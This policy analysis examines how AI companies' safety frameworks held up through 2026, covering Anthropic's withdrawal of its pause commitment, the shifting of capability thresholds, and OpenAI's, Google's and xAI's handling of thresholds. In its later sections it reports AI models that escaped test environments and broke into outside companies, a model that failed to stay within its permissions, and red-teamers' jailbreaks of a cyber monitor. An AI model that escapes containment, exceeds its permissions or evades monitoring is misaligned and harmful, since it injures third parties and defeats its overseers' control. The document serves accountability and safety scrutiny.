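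Outsiders can miss a lot when they assess a company's safeguards. For eleven months, Anthropic's blocking classifiers didn't run on its contractors' conversations, and during that time the company earned the highest grade in two editions of the index. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed the same classifiers among the industry's constructive efforts, though its experts still judged such efforts inadequate overall. Anthropic disclosed the gap a month later. Outsiders could not have found it by reading more carefully, because Anthropic's own staff had overlooked it too.

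Better access would help only if auditors checked the safeguards themselves. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Such a review could miss a filter that someone had switched off. Similarly, certifying chemical companies' management systems had no discernible effect on their emissions. None of the twelve frameworks includes a commitment to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

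Even a perfect audit of compliance would not show what companies would have done without their commitments, which is the most important comparison for judging whether commitments work as forcing functions. Every White House signatory earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies like to advertise their products' abilities. The scorecard counts this as a promise kept, although the companies would probably have reported these abilities anyway.

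Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did about each part of it and what they would have done anyway. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate how much the commitment changed. But a dated claim that it led to a particular hire, a delayed release or a new filter would at least give an auditor something to check against internal records.

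## How Anthropic's commitment to pause was withdrawn

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the most demanding promise in its policy, which was to stop making more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The other commitments depended on this one, since a threshold matters much less if a company can carry on without the safeguards it requires. Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected to reach thresholds it couldn't prepare for in time.

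### What Anthropic had promised

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for the next level. It described its ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might apply within a year or two.

The policy also set out how a pause would begin. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed for tests that would give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. A model just below the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test and still have only two thirds of the dangerous amount.

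If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume only after either finishing the safeguards or showing that the test was too cautious and designing a better one. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them.

METR's proposed escape clause, quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, set further conditions for a company that kept scaling because careless rivals were racing ahead. The company would have to keep working with governments on limits for everyone and admit that the risks from AI, including its own models, were "immediate (not future hypothetical)".

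Anthropic's clause for extreme emergencies was narrower. Even in such an emergency, the company would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case publicly. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' language models posing a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover competitors that had passed its thresholds, or were about to, without equivalent safeguards. According to GovAI, the company would then have to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The wider clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, so part of the retreat people noticed in 2026 had happened sixteen months earlier.

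### What version 3.0 removed and kept

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the stricter protections, including security at roughly RAND's SL4, to its recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It kept its ASL-3 protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the channel for staff to report violations and the yearly outside review of its procedures.

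Anthropic still says it would delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if it loses its lead.
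- All its competitors are careful. If it has strong evidence that every company with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These conditions leave out the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite, a close race in which some developers are careless. A single careless company with a highly capable model would cancel the commitment to match careful competitors, and Anthropic wouldn't have a clear lead in a close race. The conditions also don't cover a model that could help make weapons but couldn't speed up research that much. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether a condition applies.

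According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if its competitors were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. GovAI also finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

However, if Anthropic thinks the industry is imposing a high risk and justifies continuing mainly by comparing itself with competitors, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

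### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Karnofsky gives the fullest explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He led the rewrite, and a commenter on his post pointed out that he has a large financial interest in Anthropic through his wife. His argument largely matches the company's official one:

1. People at Anthropic generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps resisting those attackers' jailbreaks as well.
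2. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years.
3. Anthropic couldn't have the safeguards ready by then without halting development, potentially for years, or accepting security so strict that it would slow the company about as much.
4. If Anthropic halted alone, less careful companies would set the pace.
5. A halt would be unlikely to persuade governments to slow everyone down, because the evidence of danger would be too ambiguous.

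Anthropic is probably right that it couldn't have made its weights safe from theft by states in two years. Even one of its harshest critics in the comments agrees, and recalls telling the company's employees the same thing well before the rewrite. But Anthropic's official explanation somewhat overstates the difficulty. It cites RAND's finding that SL5 is "currently not possible", while Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry ask for roughly SL4, the level below. SL4 may also have been unachievable, but RAND's finding about SL5 doesn't show that.

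The threat of a pause also doesn't seem to have produced much urgency. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic lacked the focus it had shown in preparing for ASL-3. The new goals felt "daunting and abstract", and the choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste resources and ordinary, gradual improvements to security. This resembles the worked example, in which the company makes no extra effort on a safeguard that would be two years late.

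The claim that a unilateral pause would backfire depends on how competitors would react. Karnofsky doesn't name the companies he thinks would take advantage of a pause, so outsiders can't assess his evidence.

### The grey zone

Anthropic's argument about evidence is more original. When METR and Karnofsky developed the idea of these policies, they imagined a fairly clear line between safe and dangerous models. They expected that a company that reached it could pause and show governments why. Karnofsky now thinks this was a mistake, because there may be a vast gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous.

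Biology is the best example. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick, easy tests it can run, but passing them doesn't show that a novice could make a biological weapon in a real laboratory. A laboratory trial it supported didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

The old policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so it might have had to pause as soon as it could not show that a model was safe. But governments might act only on convincing evidence of danger, which could come much later or never. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused before then would look as if it were "crying wolf", while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks the company winning a race is the most credible one to propose a draw.

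A commenter called aysja objected that if nobody can measure the risk well enough to agree on it, no company can know that it is acting safely. The commenter argued that this uncertainty should make companies more cautious, but Anthropic responded by removing its red lines. Karnofsky replied that he doesn't accept that stricter commitments are always less reckless. He said the new policy puts Anthropic in a better position to reduce risk worldwide.

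Aysja is right that ambiguous evidence doesn't make a model safer. Such evidence might explain why a pause would fail to persuade anyone, but a pause would still keep Anthropic from building the model. The case for removing the promise therefore depends mostly on the claim that a lone halt would let less careful companies take the lead. Karnofsky thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances. He has a private document describing them, but has very little confidence that he could turn it into a reliable rule.

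### Pressure on the risk assessments

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Staff knew that if they declared a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, for weapons or automated research, the company would have to stop or slow down. He thinks this could have been "extremely damaging to the company", with little discernible benefit to the public. He recalls pressure both to find that models fell short of the thresholds and to conclude that safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

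When he says Anthropic still made no unreasonable calls, he is partly assessing his own work, because the policy was his main job there. Bias can also be hard to see in individual decisions. If the evidence on each of five questions is evenly balanced, deciding any one in the company's favour is reasonable, but deciding all five that way would be suspicious.

Outsiders did little to check those decisions while the promise was in force. When Anthropic replaced the policy, Karnofsky wrote that the company had "close to no experience" of external review. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions. But that review covered only one part of the February 2026 report, and by then the new policy had removed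 the threat of a pause.

Aysja thinks the pressure casts serious doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, and that removing the consequences is the wrong remedy. A company that no longer has to stop has less reason to pretend that its models are safe, but is also free to release dangerous ones. Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not demands from executives. That makes deliberate manipulation less likely, but Anthropic still has commercial reasons to want reassuring results.

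### The case that Anthropic broke its word

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on when making decisions, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

Aysja writes that people made career choices based on the commitment. Another commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

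The same commenter thinks the promise also misled people about strategy. Some told him that America had to beat China to powerful AI. When he answered that China would steal the models, they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. He believes some would have chosen a different strategy if they had known that preventing theft wasn't feasible without drastic measures.

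He also argues that people worried about AI put much of their talent and money into evaluations and if-then commitments instead of lobbying for rules that would slow AI directly. Karnofsky disagrees, because he has seen even less political support for slowing AI down. He adds that interest in evaluations began before if-then commitments and that evaluations have other uses.

The critics' strongest point is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive. Anthropic says it could meet the ASL-3 requirements "at reasonable costs". It kept the promise while that was the case and withdrew it when it expected the cost to become very high. If the company was always going to do that, the promise never bound it. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so for a year people outside the company relied on a commitment that one of its main advisers wanted to remove.

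### The replies

Anthropic's defenders point out that the policy always allowed revisions. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee whose old comments critics had quoted, said he had only been explaining when the policy required a pause, not whether the policy might change. A critic compared this to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, amends its privacy policy a week later and then shares them. The website would have followed its own rules, but its users would have good reason to feel deceived.

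The first version of the policy supports the critics on this point. In it, Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental", and the only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency. Removing the central commitment was not an incremental change, and Anthropic did it in ordinary competitive conditions.

Karnofsky's record is more consistent. He had suggested an escape clause for competitors in an earlier report on if-then commitments, and the commenter who complained about Anthropic's employees accepts that Karnofsky himself was clear with him. Karnofsky says he would have expected a completely new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He also says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what and who made important plans because of it. It is fair to ask for such examples, though conversations about jobs and strategy rarely leave a public record.

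Karnofsky also defends the timing. He thinks that if Anthropic had waited until the last moment and then used its escape clause, other companies would have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, without anyone reacting. The critics largely agree that an early admission is better. thezvi thanks Anthropic for its honesty and says that officially breaking the commitments is "higher integrity than silently breaking them later". He suspects that by Claude Opus 4.6, the company was already deciding mostly by whether its own arguments seemed reasonable. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still be accountable for breaking its promises.

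Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the analysis for GovAI, were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when necessary, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third, because the escape clause would have tempted the company to play down the extra risk from its own models. They were less worried than others about losing the commitment to pause, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

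They still object that a company that deploys a model without adequate safeguards now risks less damage to its reputation, and that competitors may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and that if collective action is the real problem, it should push harder for stronger regulation.

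In exchange, Anthropic offered more public information about its risks through its Roadmap and Risk Reports. By August, thezvi had decided that his early scepticism about the Risk Reports was wrong. But disclosure doesn't replace a commitment to stop, and the critics who made decisions based on that commitment can't undo them.

### How the thresholds moved

Anthropic was also changing the levels of model capability that trigger its safeguards. This can weaken a commitment as much as changing the safeguards themselves, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

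| Version | Autonomy and AI research | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Succeeds at half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert about 2–8 hours | Substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Does the work of an entry-level AI researcher, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Helps people with basic technical training |
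| 2.1 (March 2025) | Splits these into two thresholds | Adds a threshold for help to state programmes with moderate resources |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compresses two years of AI progress into one | Replaces the state threshold with significant help towards novel weapons, for example to expert-backed teams |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | No new threshold | Can "functionally substitute" for world-leading experts on novel weapons |

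In 2024, Anthropic decided that a model's ability to do the autonomy tasks didn't justify ASL-3. It made the tasks a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation instead. This looks like learning, because a model that can finish half a day's work can't necessarily survive on its own in the real world. Anthropic also dropped its sixfold safety margin because the science of testing couldn't support such a precise number.

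Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a written case, which gave more discretion to the people who judged it. In the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic objected that the decision lay with a chief executive who had a huge incentive to deploy. Another participant replied that the first version hadn't fully specified its tests either. Both points are fair. The old tests were less fixed than they looked, but outside review became more important once judgement replaced them, and the policy didn't give outsiders a vote.

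A less noticed change in March 2025 looks more convenient for Anthropic. It had promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped this promise less than eight weeks before it activated ASL-3, explaining that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups. That may be true, but Anthropic could have defined a separate safeguard for each ability. If it had tried, it might have discovered a year earlier that it couldn't meet the higher requirements.

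The 2026 change to the research threshold also favoured the company. Previously, if a model did all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. GovAI notes that version 3.0 contains neither that threshold nor a commitment to make such a case. In the same document, Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, although the one it had just removed was roughly of that kind.

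AI progress is also hard to measure. It has no agreed unit, and Anthropic has revised the research threshold twice more since February. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because models have become too capable for its best task-based tests. These difficulties justify changing how Anthropic measures the risk, but they don't explain why it dropped the earlier warning.

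Anthropic changed the novel weapons threshold within three months. In February, a model met it if it could "significantly help" a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. In May, Anthropic introduced the requirement that a model be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the company calls it a clarification.

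A model could meet the February threshold without meeting the one from May. Suppose a model halves the time that a team of experts needs to design a new pathogen, but the team still can't manage without its leading virologist. The model would probably meet the February threshold because it has significantly helped the team, but it wouldn't meet the May threshold because it hasn't replaced the virologist.

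Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change. Almost any capable assistant helps experts to some extent, so the old wording might have flagged models that added little danger. The company also broadened the definition to include weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19. The February version required potential harm far beyond that.

Convenience is also a less obvious motive for the change than it would have been under the old policy, because reaching the threshold no longer requires a pause. Anthropic must instead apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and share its findings about the most worrying threats with policymakers. But a company may still prefer not to announce that its product can help create a new pandemic. The change matters most for a model that meets the February wording but not the May wording, because Anthropic can report that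 the model hasn't reached the threshold.

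## What companies did when a threshold was reached

A promised safeguard matters most when a model is about to cross the threshold that requires it. If the safeguard isn't ready, the company can delay the release, accept a weaker safeguard, decide that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, or change the rule. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025, its classifiers were ready and it released the model, but it had narrowed its security rule eight days earlier. Most of the later cases come from OpenAI, and from Anthropic after it dropped its commitment to pause.

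### OpenAI's first High rating for cyberattacks

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it predicted that its models would soon reach the High level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Red-teamers began testing a new cyber monitor in December. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks.

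According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of the company's warning tests, which cover hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, and it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It applied the rating anyway because it couldn't rule it out, much as Anthropic had done with ASL-3.

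OpenAI's framework forbids it to release a model rated High without safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported at the launch. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and set up automated monitors that send risky traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable of hacking. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity. OpenAI later applied similar safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them.

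These safeguards were in place on release day, but testers had already found ways around the main monitor:

- Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones and 14 partial ones.
- In another 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases in which the monitor should have blocked something but didn't.
- The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that fits in a single message. With up to 200 attempts per request, it worked on about 78% of the forbidden requests that OpenAI supplied.
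- On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 78% of the risky prompts, and about 63% of the prompts it flagged were false alarms.

OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the jailbreaks because it expected to fix them, and because anyone who got past the monitor could still lose their account. The second argument is reasonable for hacking campaigns, which often take many sessions. But OpenAI also decided for itself how strong the safeguards had to be, so the rule ensured that safeguards existed but not that they were hard to beat.

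### The missing safeguards

Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out a different set of safeguards, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group believed the High rating should have triggered these too (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

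OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability in OpenAI's tests. But OpenAI published this clarification in the same document as the model's safety results. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety advocacy group Encode, said the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

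If the critics' reading is correct, OpenAI released the model before the required safeguards were ready. OpenAI acknowledged that it monitored its own staff's use of the model only after the fact. Such monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for a Safeguards Report, the document in which the company argues that its protections are adequate.

OpenAI's own reading also depends on a weak measurement, because the company said it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes. It assumed that the model might be dangerous at hacking because it couldn't rule this out, but that the model lacked autonomy because the substitute tests hadn't shown any. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it might have had to provide the missing safeguards.

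The Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. GPT-5.3-Codex only partly fits that description, because OpenAI followed the rule on protecting against misuse by customers but chose the less demanding reading of the rule on internal use. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked.

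### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI's framework has a higher level, Critical. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" if a model reached Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

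Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several safety experts thought the models had reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed but admitted that the definition left room for dispute, because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about whether the models were Critical, but said it would publish a technical report after a review.

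Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the extra safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the break-in had reportedly worked on their own for days, so the company could no longer rely on the same excuse. Because they were newer models, this doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong in February.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

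On 7 August, less than four weeks after the break-in, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, according to a Reuters report that day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further delays to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The company paused this training for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

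On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattack capability, the first of its models to receive that rating, and it began releasing the model two days later. It gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

OpenAI declared the threshold crossed and slowed its work, roughly as the framework's supporters would have hoped. But it had promised to halt only until it had specified adequate standards, and it could decide when it had done so. The release came less than a month after its first warning. The restrictions on hacking are better evidence than the slowdown that the threshold mattered, because they address the danger the rating describes.

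GPT-6.1 Astra faced a longer delay. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October release in late September because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI's capability thresholds poorly capture the stated reason for this delay, because they describe what a model can do rather than how it behaves.

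### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels so it has time to prepare. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, the company disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It thought a revised model might reach the Critical Capability Level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. In August 2025, a more powerful version called Deep Think passed the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, and Google released it with extra safeguards.

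Google did not withhold a model after either alert, and was not required to, because an alert obliges the company to prepare, not to stop. This is probably why Google announced the alerts so readily. The case fits well with Karnofsky's argument that softer consequences make companies more honest about danger. However, an alert is useful only if the preparation is good enough, and outsiders could see little of that preparation.

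A later incident suggests that Google's preparation had gaps. On 18 September 2026, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies that May during a test of its hacking abilities. The disclosure followed an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. These simple methods don't show that the model had reached a dangerous level of skill, but Google's models could still reach real companies from a test nearly a year after the first cyber alert.

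### xAI's missed deadline

The Seoul pledge gave companies until a summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. By then, xAI had published only a draft, which applied to future models. It said it would finish the document within three months but published the final version in August, about three months late.

The final version was also weaker than the draft in places. In July, between the draft and the final version, xAI released Grok 4 without the expected report on test results. It published a safety document for the model in August, weeks after customers had started using it. xAI kept to its release schedule even though its safety documents were late, and critics had little way to pressure the company except through bad publicity.

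### Anthropic delays a model without a rule

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Amodei announced several delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a release. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* makes clear that they apply to the training of the company's next model. Anthropic had done, or planned to do, four different things:

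- Release: it paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This pause had no fixed length.
- Internal use: it limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- Training: it moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January for its next model. It wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions.
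- Research: it will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later models.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites a recent METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks brings about as much progress on those tasks as twelve weeks did a year earlier.

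Anthropic is using the delay to work on security, alignment and monitoring. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, it had already moved dozens of people to these areas from training and related teams, and was moving well over 100 in total. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights. Smaller research projects continued during the delay. Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, which is several times as long as the wait Anthropic is trying out.

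Anthropic's written policy doesn't seem to have required the training delay. It commits the company to delay highly capable models if it is clearly ahead or if all its competitors are careful. Amodei's remark about how close the leading companies are makes a clear lead unlikely, and he didn't claim that any condition in the policy applied. The policy might have contributed to the release pause if the inadequate classifiers were the ones for chemical and biological weapons, since Anthropic still promises ASL-3 protections against those weapons. But Amodei didn't cite a threshold. He described a standard that the company believed more capable models needed.

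Anthropic held back models because their safeguards weren't good enough, which is close to what the old commitment should have produced. This suggests that a company can sometimes hold back models without a rule requiring it. But outsiders can't check whether the next model would have been ready to train in November, and Amodei has an interest in showing that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he had said in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months.

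A company that delays voluntarily can end the delay whenever it likes. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe it couldn't do so safely. thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how he would recognise that point or why he would then stop. A written threshold is supposed to define that point in advance.

### Rival explanations for the 2026 delays

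Apart from written thresholds, the most obvious explanation for what companies did is the summer's break-ins. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, and Meta disclosed a similar incident days later. California's safety law didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, so the law doesn't explain why OpenAI disclosed it.

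Anthropic's RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company responded to an incident by pausing outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. It restarted most of this work after adding classifiers that detect and block a model's attempts to escape. OpenAI, which has a cyber threshold, also paused some of its reinforcement learning that summer. A serious incident therefore seems to be enough to make a company pause, with or without a threshold. But this is a sample of only two companies, and OpenAI's incident was more alarming because its models had to break out of a closed environment.

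Anthropic also expanded its security work without an incident prompting it. In April 2026, months before anyone disclosed a break-in, its security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using far more autonomous agents. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. It also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them.

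Anthropic doesn't mention a capability threshold as a reason for any of this. But it required each team to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, a kind of forcing function without a public goal. Partly as a result, its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, which addresses the same problem as the egress limits it had called preliminary in 2025. Its earlier ASL-3 work may have made this easier. Anthropic published this account after its models had broken into other organisations, so it had good reason to emphasise what it had done beforehand.

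Political pressure probably affected how Anthropic presented the November delay. Johnson notes that voters' anger about AI played a large part in the US midterm elections, held less than a month earlier. Amodei announced the company's measures in an essay proposing federal legislation, and described them as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". A company that wants lawmakers to require delays is more persuasive if it has accepted one itself. This could explain why Anthropic publicised its decision, but the company could have made a smaller gesture if it only wanted publicity.

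The stock market's effect on the decision to delay is harder to judge. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Investors who want rapid growth might discourage a delay, but a serious incident could cost them far more than a delay would. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, but this is weak evidence that investors approved, because share prices move for many reasons. The announcement came after the offering, so it couldn't reduce the amount Anthropic raised.

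The written rule had its clearest effect in February 2026, when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. OpenAI had no proof that the model was dangerous and no public disaster to respond to, and it gave the rating as its reason for activating the safeguards. The rule explains why the safeguards applied to that model, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have built them anyway. Anthropic introduced strict cyber safeguards for Fable 5 without a formal threshold. For GPT-6 Astra, the Critical rating probably influenced the restrictions on hacking, but the break-in explains the pause at least as well as the rating does.

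| Case | Did the company declare a threshold crossed? | Were the safeguards ready? | What gave way | Role of the written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes, High, as a precaution | Yes for customers, though testers could beat them; disputed for internal use | The strength of the safeguards and, according to critics, the rule | Clear for customer safeguards |
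| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Yes, Critical | Not at first | The timetable, by weeks, and public access to hacking abilities | Probable, alongside the break-in |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No new threshold cited | No, the model didn't reliably stay within its limits | The release date | Not shown |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini alerts, 2025 | Only early warnings | Extra safeguards for weapons; faster preparation for cyberattacks | No visible delay | Prompted preparation |
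| xAI: Grok 4, July 2025 | No | The framework was unfinished and the safety report missing | The deadline and the report | Not shown |
| Anthropic: security push, April 2026 | No | No, by its own assessment | New features and some research | Not shown |
| Anthropic: delays announced in November 2026 | No | No, the classifiers fell short of its own standard | Release dates, internal use and the start of training | Not shown |

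## Public goals, outside evaluators and law

Anthropic no longer promises to stop if its safeguards fall behind. It now publishes safety goals with dates and lets some outsiders examine its risk assessments. Several governments have begun to require companies to follow their own safety frameworks.

### What happened to the February goals

The Frontier Safety Roadmap tests whether a public goal can motivate a company without binding it. Anthropic (2026) reserves the right to change the goals but says it will try not to weaken them just because it can't meet them. It logs each change and archives the old wording. By 19 October 2026, the eight goals it set in February had the following status.

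| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed; Anthropic later moved the deadline for one project |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Completed, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Check that training and behaviour match Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired, with part of the work unfinished |
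| Find jailbreaks better than bug bounty participants do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Fully automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Move towards monitoring all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open; Anthropic added goals for data centres and platforms |

Anthropic completed four of its eight goals, but three of those four were fairly easy to meet. A company can almost guarantee that it will launch a project or write an internal report, and Anthropic said in February that it was highly confident of doing both. Publishing policy proposals isn't much harder. Of the four, only the jailbreak goal required a measurable improvement that Anthropic wasn't sure it could achieve.

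Anthropic also decided not to set a follow-up goal on data retention because it thought other internal processes would provide "adequate forcing functions". If it was right, it can get some safety work done without a public goal.

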